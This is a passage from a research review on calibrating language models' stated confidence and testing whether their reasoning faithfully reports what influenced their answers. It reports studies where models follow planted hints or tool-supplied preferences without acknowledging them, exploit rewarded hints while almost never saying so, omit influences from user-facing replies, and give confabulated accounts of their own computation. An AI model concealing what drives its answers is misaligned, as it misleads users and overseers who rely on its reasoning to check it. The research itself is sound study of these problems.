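The Brier score also works without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability wᵢ that a model gives to each percentage i from 0 to 100, and train it to reduce

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (c − i/100)²

Suppose a model is right in 70% of cases that look alike to it. If ordinary fine-tuning uses text that says "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one, cross-entropy is lowest when the model writes "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" the other three times, at random, whereas the ConfTuner loss is lowest when it writes "70%" every time. Li and colleagues prove that the ConfTuner loss is always lowest when the model puts all the probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right.

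The method needs only one answer per question, and 2,000 HotpotQA questions were enough. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.59 to 0.67, while a version trained with *SaySelf* stayed at 0.59. Training also raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.65 when Li and colleagues replaced the percentage with "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, terms the training had not used. This is evidence that the model learned more than a particular form of words.

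Other results suggest that much of the confidence could come from information available to outsiders. When the model stated its confidence before answering, AUROC was still 0.64, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on seeing the answer. Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, although about three-quarters of the difference came from one dataset. GPT-4o had no comparable training and might have done better with it, but an outside model could evidently be trained to predict GPT-4o's errors at least as well as GPT-4o's own stated confidence did.

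### Rewarding a match with internal confidence

RLCR and ConfTuner train factual calibration, because they score confidence against the truth. Liu and colleagues mainly train faithful calibration, using reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF). Their model states a confidence for each sentence of its response, and they estimate its internal confidence from how consistent that sentence is with the model's other responses to the same question. The main part of the reward depends on how closely the stated confidence matches this estimate. RLMF also rewards right answers, factual calibration and the correct format.

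For the Noda question, whose correct answer is 20, the two targets can be far apart:

| Answers in ten attempts | Answer the model is rating | Confidence that earns the most under RLCR | Confidence that best matches internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 every time | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seven times, 19 twice, 22 once | 20 | 100% | 70% |
| 20 seven times, 19 twice, 22 once | 19 | 0% | 20% |
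| 19 every time | 19 | 0% | 100% |

Under RLCR, the ideal confidence for a single question is always 0% or 100%, but on new questions a model can approach this ideal only as far as it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The last row is the "honest mistake" that Yona and colleagues describe. In that case, RLCR penalises the model's certainty, whereas a reward for faithfulness counts it as correct.

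The metacognitive part of RLMF adds a second judgement. After each response, the model predicts what share of its confidence figures match its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues compare the prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of four figures match, a prediction of 75% gives Z = 1, and a prediction of 25% gives Z = 0.75. Training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When a response is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Faithful responses that the model also judges accurately therefore influence training the most.

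Liu and colleagues measured the result with cMFG*, a score for faithfulness across different levels of internal confidence, with a maximum of 1. They trained on PopQA and averaged the scores over ten datasets. For comparison, they also used Eikema and colleagues' method to train models on hedged sentences.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on hedged sentences | Standard reinforcement learning | RLMF |
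|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The reported gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is a relative gain in faithfulness, from 0.51 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. For Llama, the relative gain was 9%. Standard reinforcement learning worked for Qwen on PopQA, where it scored 0.75, but it scored only 0.20 on HaluEval, another of the test datasets. RLMF scored 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets, so most of its advantage for Qwen was in transfer to new tasks.

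These results support the tracking hypothesis more directly than RLCR's do, because the score compares the model's stated confidence with its own behaviour. On PopQA, stated confidence followed internal confidence at both low and high levels, which could not happen if the model always stated the same confidence. But no outside model received the same training, so the experiment does not show how closely such a model could have matched the internal confidence by judging the questions and answers.

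Liu and colleagues use RLMF only to train the confidence numbers. A separate Gemini model then turns the numbers into hedges and rewrites the response around them. They chose this approach partly because they object to Eikema and colleagues' sentence templates, and partly because reinforcement learning may also settle on a few stock phrases. Human raters found the rewritten text more natural than the template-trained model's in 98% of comparisons. Their results give less support to their objection that templates generalise poorly. Llama trained on the templates was consistently less faithful than with RLMF, but it scored 0.69 on PopQA and between 0.63 and 0.70 on the other nine datasets, so it did not deteriorate much on new tasks. Rewriting had little effect on faithfulness, with average scores of 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Because Gemini produced the natural wording, that wording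 is not evidence of self-knowledge in the model that supplied the numbers.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, combine the two targets. They measure how spread out a model's answers are, use a separate set of graded answers to convert the spread into a probability of error, and reward the model for stating a figure close to that probability. They compared this with a Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B:

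| Reward | Correlation with the spread-based target | AUROC on trivia and general knowledge | Calibration error there | AUROC on mathematics | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.52 | 42.0% | 0.54 | 32.2% |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 0.83 | 15.7% | 0.67 | 33.3% |
| Spread-based target | 0.67 | 0.82 | 7.2% | 0.67 | 3.2% |

The Brier reward contained no information about the spread of the answers, but training with it produced stated confidences that correlated fairly well with that spread. A model that learns to predict its errors therefore also learns something about its consistency. The spread-based reward gave much better calibration but no better discrimination. Its target is the same for every answer to a question, so a model could have learned it partly from how hard the question looked, and the results do not show whether it did.

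### Transfer to another way of reporting

If training connects a model's internal uncertainty to what it reports, the improvement should carry over to other ways of reporting uncertainty. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* by using supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1-mini on labels derived from its own answers. They trained it either to state a numerical confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. For the confidence task, they converted the consistency of the model's answers into expected accuracy.

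The table gives results on three datasets not used in training. For single questions, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For pairs, it measures how often the model chooses the question it answers more consistently.

| Training | Single questions: TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench | Pairs: TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
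| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Single questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pairs | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Each skill carried over to new subjects such as medicine, but training on one did not improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines, which counts against the idea that training had made one general signal of uncertainty available for any report. Both routines might still use internal uncertainty, since the model might need to learn separately how to turn the signal into a number and how to compare two signals. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but helped Llama 3.1 70B only with single questions.

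*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer with a different training method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA). ESMA makes many copies of a model with small random changes to their parameters, scores each copy, and shifts the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether it answered correctly. Because the conversations are separate, the model cannot judge its knowledge by reading its answer.

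They measure discrimination as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model says "yes", F is the same share for questions it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. After training, Qwen2.5 1.5B said "yes" to about 58% of the questions it answered correctly and 23% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.93, compared with 0.20 before. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of yes-or-no judgement reached 0.40, and the better of two reinforcement learning methods reached 0.70.

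Park and colleagues also show that calibration can improve greatly with little gain in discrimination. An existing calibration method cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5 3B from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised the model's AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. With ESMA, it reached 0.75.

They then tested a format that ESMA had not trained, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The 3B model answered when it knew and declined when it did not in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%. Always answering or always declining could not have reached that figure, so the transfer supports the tracking hypothesis. But both formats involve a single question, so this is a smaller step than the one from rating to comparing.

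Another experiment separated knowledge from familiarity with a subject. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. An outsider who did not know which facts the model had learned could hardly have predicted its successes, so the design is a strong test of whether the model has access to its own state. The result is much less secure, because the apparent improvement depends on very few "yes" replies. The model was right on 51.1% of the questions, and its "yes" or "no" matched its success on 49.0%. Those figures fit a d′ of 0.65 only if it said "no" to more than 99% of the questions.

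### Recovering the confidence from the reasoning

When a model reasons before stating its confidence, it may base that confidence on what it has just written. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 270 questions. They controlled how long the model reasoned, but did not train it. Without reasoning, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80.

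On factual recall questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers were not the main reason for the gain in AUROC. Reasoning made the model's confidence more informative, even though Kirchhof and colleagues found that it did not help models list the answers they would give.

Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning alone to GPT-4o-mini and measured its uncertainty about the final answer. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no uncertainty signal it can access directly, and must generate possible answers in its reasoning before it can estimate its confidence.

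A model may have a signal that it reports only after training, as Cacioli's Gemma model did. Both that model and the ESMA models learned to give informative reports without reasoning first. DeepSeek's confidence and GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about individual answers even though they were equally good overall at separating right answers from wrong ones.

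The reader's success shows that an accurate figure after long reasoning is no evidence of privileged access. Such a figure also fails Lindsey's condition that a state must influence its description without passing through text the model has already written. But the result does not favour the wording hypothesis, because the figure may depend on real differences between the possibilities raised in the reasoning. The reasoning might have caused the stated confidence, or the same internal uncertainty might have shaped both. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning and see whether the confidence changes too.

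## Whether written reasoning and reflection do what they say

Most experiments on written reasoning measure its effect on a model's answers, because answers are easier to check than levels of confidence. These experiments still bear on self-scrutiny, because models trained to reason at length often state an answer and then write "wait" or "let me check", and researchers can see whether the answer changes afterwards.

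In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics collections. Another model marked every line that proposed an answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection.

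Over 90% of reflections ended by confirming the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct themselves, because it includes reflections that follow a right answer and so have nothing to correct. If 80 of 100 reflections follow a right answer and the model corrects one in ten of the 20 wrong answers, only 2 of the 100 reflections are corrective. The share of wrong answers that are followed by a right one is more informative. Kang and colleagues report this share for two smaller models that they fine-tuned themselves, and it was between 3.6% and 5.9%.

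A reflection that confirms an answer can also be useful, because it justifies more confidence in the answer if it could have exposed a mistake. The low repair rates suggest that the models' reflections seldom exposed mistakes. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what one would expect if doubt prompted the reflections. On hard problems, though, they may do more of their checking before they propose an answer.

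### Fine-tuning on more reflection

Kang and colleagues then tested what a model learns from examples of reflection. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the correct answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the solutions short at the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and having the original model write a final reply from there. They describe these sets as containing one to six reflections per solution. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems and the set with the least covered 6,754.

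Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on sets of solutions that contained different amounts of reflection. When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions, the models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain. Everything the models wrote after their first answers added only 0.3 points, although they wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions improve a model's first attempt by showing it several routes to the same answer. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the sets also differed in how many problems they covered.

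All the solutions in these sets reached the correct answer, so the reflections had little to correct and may have taught the models only to confirm answers. To address this, Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they took two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one in which a reflection corrected a wrong answer and one in which every reflection confirmed a right answer. They varied how many problems came with the first kind of solution.

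| Problems shown with a correction | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrong answers repaired at the next attempt | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers repaired at the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| Half | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| All | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Training on thousands of examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves. One possible reason is that the mistakes in the examples were made by Qwen3-8B. The models being trained might have made different mistakes on the same problems, so the examples would have taught them what a correction looks like but not where their own reasoning goes wrong. Generic labels don't show a model where its own reasoning goes wrong either. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains a model to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction, since every token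 of the example counts towards the loss.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They tested two models before and after training that rewarded right answers. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

Reflection still improved accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. They recovered 0.9 of those points by using a small classifier, given only the problem, to allow more reflection where it seemed likely to help.

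### Training the check directly

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make the checks more effective in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. They had a model answer mathematics problems and then criticise its own solutions. They kept only the critiques that arrived at the known correct answer, and fine-tuned the model to write such critiques when shown a problem and a solution. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, adding a score from GPT-4o for how truthful, specific and constructive its reflections were.

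To test the critiques, they gave the model another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Seven of the answers were correct before the review. The last column of the table shows the reviewing model's score when it solved the same problems itself.

| Reviewing model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review | Accuracy when solving alone |
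|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model could solve more than half of these problems, but only a fifth of the answers were right after its review, so it was not using the ability it had. Training narrowed the gap, but even the best reviewer would have done better by ignoring the solution it was shown. A reviewer can repair an answer by solving the problem again without finding the error, so the repairs are weak evidence that the model learned to examine reasoning. The test is also small, and fine-tuning led to three more repaired answers.

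Wang and colleagues also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", the share of reflection phrases that appear in correct responses. This ratio doesn't show that reflection had any effect. A model that writes "wait" five times in every response and is right 40% of the time has a ratio of 0.4, even if it would have given the same answers without writing "wait".

Still, Wang and colleagues' training changed the model's reviews, whereas Kang and colleagues' examples of correction did not change the repair rate. The difference is probably in the labels. Wang and colleagues' model was always given a solution, and the correct critique depended on whether that solution was right, so the model had to judge the solution to lower its loss. Kang and colleagues' models could lower theirs by learning to write long solutions that sometimes include corrections.

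An experiment outside language suggests that fine-tuning may fail to teach reflection at all. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, worked with a model that reads laboratory measurements of a peptide, a short protein, and writes out its amino acids one by one. They planted wrong amino acids in the training sequences, each followed by a special token meaning "reflect" and then the right amino acid. They left the planted errors out of the loss so that the model learned to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

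A model that received this training only during fine-tuning never used the "reflect" token afterwards. Models trained this way from the start used it in 2.3% to 4.5% of their outputs. About 13% of those uses fixed an error, and 63% to 68% repeated the amino acid already written.

The gains in accuracy were much larger than these corrections can explain. Visible corrections fixed something in roughly 0.6% of outputs (4.5% × 12.7%), assuming an output that uses the token contains about one reflection. But the share of human peptides the model got entirely right rose from 43.3% to 56.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the planted errors, which kept changing and made the training sequences harder to memorise. As with Kang and colleagues' models, training on reflection mainly improved what the model wrote the first time.

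Fine-tuning may not fail in language models as it did in the peptide model. The peptide model had no way to express doubt until Zhang and colleagues added a token for it, whereas a language model's pretraining data already contains many examples of people correcting themselves. Language models can easily learn self-correction phrases, but what effect those phrases have is an open question.

### Planting a reason

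A model's reflection can leave its answer unchanged and still describe accurately why the model gave it. To check such a description, an experimenter needs to know at least one real cause of the answer. The usual method is to supply one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses the following procedure, shown here for a multiple-choice version of the Noda question:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, say 20.
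2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes Noda was 22.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to 22.
4. Read the reasoning and see whether it admits that the hint influenced the answer.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the reasoning admits the influence. If the model writes that it remembers a profile of Noda and never mentions the professor, the case counts as unfaithful. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments with word pairs and stockings used the same principle. The hint test records a model's answers with and without the hint, so its results can also serve as labels for training a model to predict what it would have said without the hint.

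Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased language models' prompts, for example by arranging worked examples so that the right option always appeared in the same position. The models followed the bias and explained their answers without mentioning it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of Claude models and observed whether the answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the reasoning, and on others very little.

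In 2025, Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Their unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so detail did not indicate honesty. Detail did not indicate truth in Johansson and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment either. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

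Young repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and changed to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied openly on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model was a poor guide to its rate. The kind of hint mattered as well:

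| What the hint said | Cases in which the answer followed it | Reasoning admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

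The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position, and too few answers followed it for a useful comparison. Models least often acknowledged the influence of a hint that presented an answer as their own earlier one. This is a concern for self-scrutiny, because a model that writes "What supports this?" below an answer it has already given is under the same pressure to be consistent.

These percentages depend heavily on the method of measurement. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and offers several explanations, including blunter hints and a more lenient judge. Two ways of grading the same responses also produced different rates. A keyword search, with a panel of models judging unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. It seems the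 reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't acknowledge that the opinion had decided the answer. A self-scrutiny narrative could likewise include a real influence among several reasons but misstate which one mattered.

A model's reasoning also differs from its final reply to the user. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final reply in about 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its replies. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but the user loses the information either way. Self-scrutiny in the final reply could therefore disclose less than the reasoning behind it.

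### Influences that arrive by other routes

An assistant that reads emails or searches files can be influenced by information the user never mentioned. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

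The reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the model had to infer the preference than when it could read it in a summary. They were also less common when the preference came through a tool than when it came from the user, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1 32B).

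A low rate is a bigger problem for a model that often follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half of the answers follow the cue and this is stated in the reasoning for 40% of those, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs than for user messages.

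In some cases, the reasoning may not mention the cue because the cue had no influence on the answer. The test used only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, and the answers matched the cue in only 43% to 58% of cases, so some matching answers might have taken the same side without it. Such coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less effect. Answers matched least often when the preference was implicit and came through a tool, which is also where the models reported following it least.

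In a part of the experiment that comes close to asking "What supports this?", Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool outputs and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted preferences in the user's message more often. The instruction did reduce silent adoption from tool outputs in GLM 5.2 and both DeepSeek V4 models. Asking a model to name its sources can therefore help, but some models cite sources without becoming more open about what influenced them.

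### Describing a method the model did not use

Hints test whether a model reports an outside influence. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes an example about the model's own method, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 when it replies with the sum alone. The researchers identified internal features, which are patterns of activation that represent something recognisable, and followed how these affected one another. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95.

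When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method does give 95, so checking the explanation would reveal no error. The model had presumably learned it from people's explanations of addition, while its actual way of adding developed separately during training. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly gave reasons they had learned from their culture.

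The example is a clear case of confabulation because the researchers could compare the model's explanation with its computation. It covers one small sum that the model did without writing out any steps. If the model had written out the columns first, it could have used those digits to get the answer, and its schoolbook explanation might then have been true.

### Reasoning that helps without making sense

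When a model answers better after writing out its reasoning, the improvement may not come from what the reasoning means. Some researchers have tested this by training models on reasoning that is wrong or irrelevant. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes small models that learned to find routes through mazes from examples showing every step of a search algorithm. These models often wrote invalid search steps and still found a correct route. The researchers then paired each maze with the search steps for a different one. Models trained on these mismatched examples found routes about as well, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

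Larger language models depend more on what the reasoning steps contain. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on long solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with fine-tuning on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The models seem to have needed examples in which one step led to the next, whether or not the examples were correct.

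A single word can have a large effect on accuracy too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B before its training as an assistant. Without any inserted word, the model solved 38% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. It solved 69% to 71% when the word "Okay" was inserted in the first or second paragraph of its solution. Inserting the word later lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

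The word "Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, but after an early "Okay", the model's activations became more like those for worked reasoning in its training data. This suggests that the word signals what kind of text to write next. The researchers confirmed that training alone can produce such an effect by editing the training data so that an arbitrary phrase had about the same effect on accuracy as an instruction to reason.

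"How sure am I?" could work in the same way. If careful text usually follows that question in training, writing it may make a model more careful, whether or not the model draws on its own uncertainty. In Damani and colleagues' work, written analysis slightly improved the model's calibration, possibly for this reason. A better score after self-scrutiny is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. Telling them apart requires the control that *SaySelf* lacked, a passage of the same form taken from another question.

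### When the model needs the reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that hint tests give too pessimistic a picture. METR points out that a model can take in a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about tasks in which it does need to write. A model that has to work through several steps in writing will leave a record of them.

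*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps of a model's reasoning look with how much they affect the answer. Over 100 questions, 58% of responses contained at least one step that mattered to the answer. When the prompt included a cue to the answer, the figure fell to 15%. With the cue, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but its answer mostly no longer depended on it.

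To test the second half, METR varied how hard the hints were to use. One hint gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, and another hid it in an email exchange about a brainteaser. METR first measured how well a model could decode each hint without writing out its reasoning. It then added the hints to mathematics problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely, and a right answer meant the model had used the hint.

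METR's main result comes from 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B had hints that they could not decode without writing. METR found only three runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. When OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and reply, it detected 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had used a hint, and wrongly suspected 3.8% of honest solutions. It detected about 99% even when the hints needed no decoding.

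This is strong evidence that the reasoning a model needs for a task shows what the model is doing, but weaker evidence that the model describes itself truthfully. METR counted a run as faithful if the steps were visible, whatever the model said about their origin. In one of METR's invented examples, a model claims to have seen the numbers in a dream and then multiplies and adds them as the hint requires, which counts as faithful under this relaxed standard. The models were not reliably faithful under the stricter standard, which requires them to acknowledge the hint, even when the hints were complex.

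METR's prompts may also have made the models mention the hints more often, as METR acknowledges. Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt that made the models use them. METR also tried prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and found that its results held up against modest attempts.

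METR's distinction lets us judge a passage of self-scrutiny by whether the model needs to write it. A model can recall Noda's age without written steps, so nothing forces its account of where the answer came from to be accurate. Confidence may be different, since the DeepSeek-R1 model that Podolak and Verma tested apparently did need to write to judge its answers. Training can reduce that need. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model kept most of its improvement in calibration when they told it to skip its written analysis.

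## Training models to explain their own choices

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how their own answers would change if a hint were removed. They made the training labels from hint tests, so each label, unlike a generic one, starts as a measured fact about the model. It may stop being true as training changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose that, before training, a model answers a multiple-choice version of the Noda question with 22 when a hint favours 22, and with 20 when there is no hint. Its training label is therefore that removing the hint would change the answer to 20. Training might happen to make the model less suggestible, so that it now answers 20 with or without the hint. If it has only learned to reproduce its labels, it will still predict a change, but if its explanations depend on what it would actually do, it will write that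 the answer would stay the same, despite its label.

### Old labels and new behaviour

Guo and colleagues created such conflicts as follows:

1. The original model answers each question with and without a cue, such as a hint.
2. Software turns each pair of answers into a label, such as "would change to B".
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write these labels, while a penalty keeps its answers close to the original ones.
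4. The trained model answers new questions with and without the cue. These answers give a second set of correct explanations, which describe its current behaviour.

The training loss is

L = explanation loss + λ · D(p₀‖p)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the labels. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answer probabilities, p₀, and the trained model's, p. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

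The experiments tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks. In the first, the cue was a hint in a multiple-choice exam question. In the second, the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and the cue was an instruction before the story. In the third, the model decided whether to comply with a request, and the cue described the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher.

The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but did not prevent it. Where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the first task, 82% on the second and 63% on the third, even though none of its labels had described that new behaviour. The third task was the hardest because another model had to judge from a free-form reply whether the trained model had refused.

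Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's own. On the exam questions, both answers matched the original ones in about 54% of cases during training, compared with 86% with the penalty. Self-scrutiny training could have the same problem, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Cacioli's Gemma model became less accurate while it learned to state its confidence, so its answers must have changed from the ones its labels described.

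Guo and colleagues then looked for a shared cause of the answers and the explanations. They took two questions that had the same hint but got different responses from the model. They copied activations from one question to the other, at one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far this moved the answer and the explanation. Copies that moved the answer a lot usually moved the explanation a lot too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 for the original model.

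This is good evidence that the explanations are grounded, since the experimenters changed the model's state but not the wording of the question. The link is incomplete, though. An explanation also has to state what the model would answer without the hint, and for that answer the correlation appeared only when activations from a question where the hint mattered replaced those from a question where it did not, and not the other way round. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

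In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a model new behaviour without training it on any explanations of that behaviour. They invented multiple-choice questions about fictitious science, such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a crystal, and trained the model on the answers. At the same time, they trained it to explain the effect of hints on real questions. Its explanations were correct 90.5% of the time for the invented questions, and 79.8% for invented questions it had never seen. A model without the invented training data explained this model's behaviour no better than chance. The comparable result for doubt would be a model that learns new facts and becomes more confident about them without training on any new narratives.

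### How wrong the labels can be

Guo and colleagues suspected that a model's explanations match its current behaviour only if most of the training labels do too. They recomputed the labels from the model's current behaviour at every training step and made a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70% of the labels were right, the explanations described the current model better than the original one. At 60% or below, they described neither well. The model's behaviour had moved equally far from the original in all these runs, so the accuracy of the labels seemed to matter more than how close the model stayed to the original.

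They also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour. The correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53% of examples. Even when every training explanation described Llama's behaviour, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. But only 69% were correct, compared with 88% when Qwen was trained on explanations of its own behaviour.

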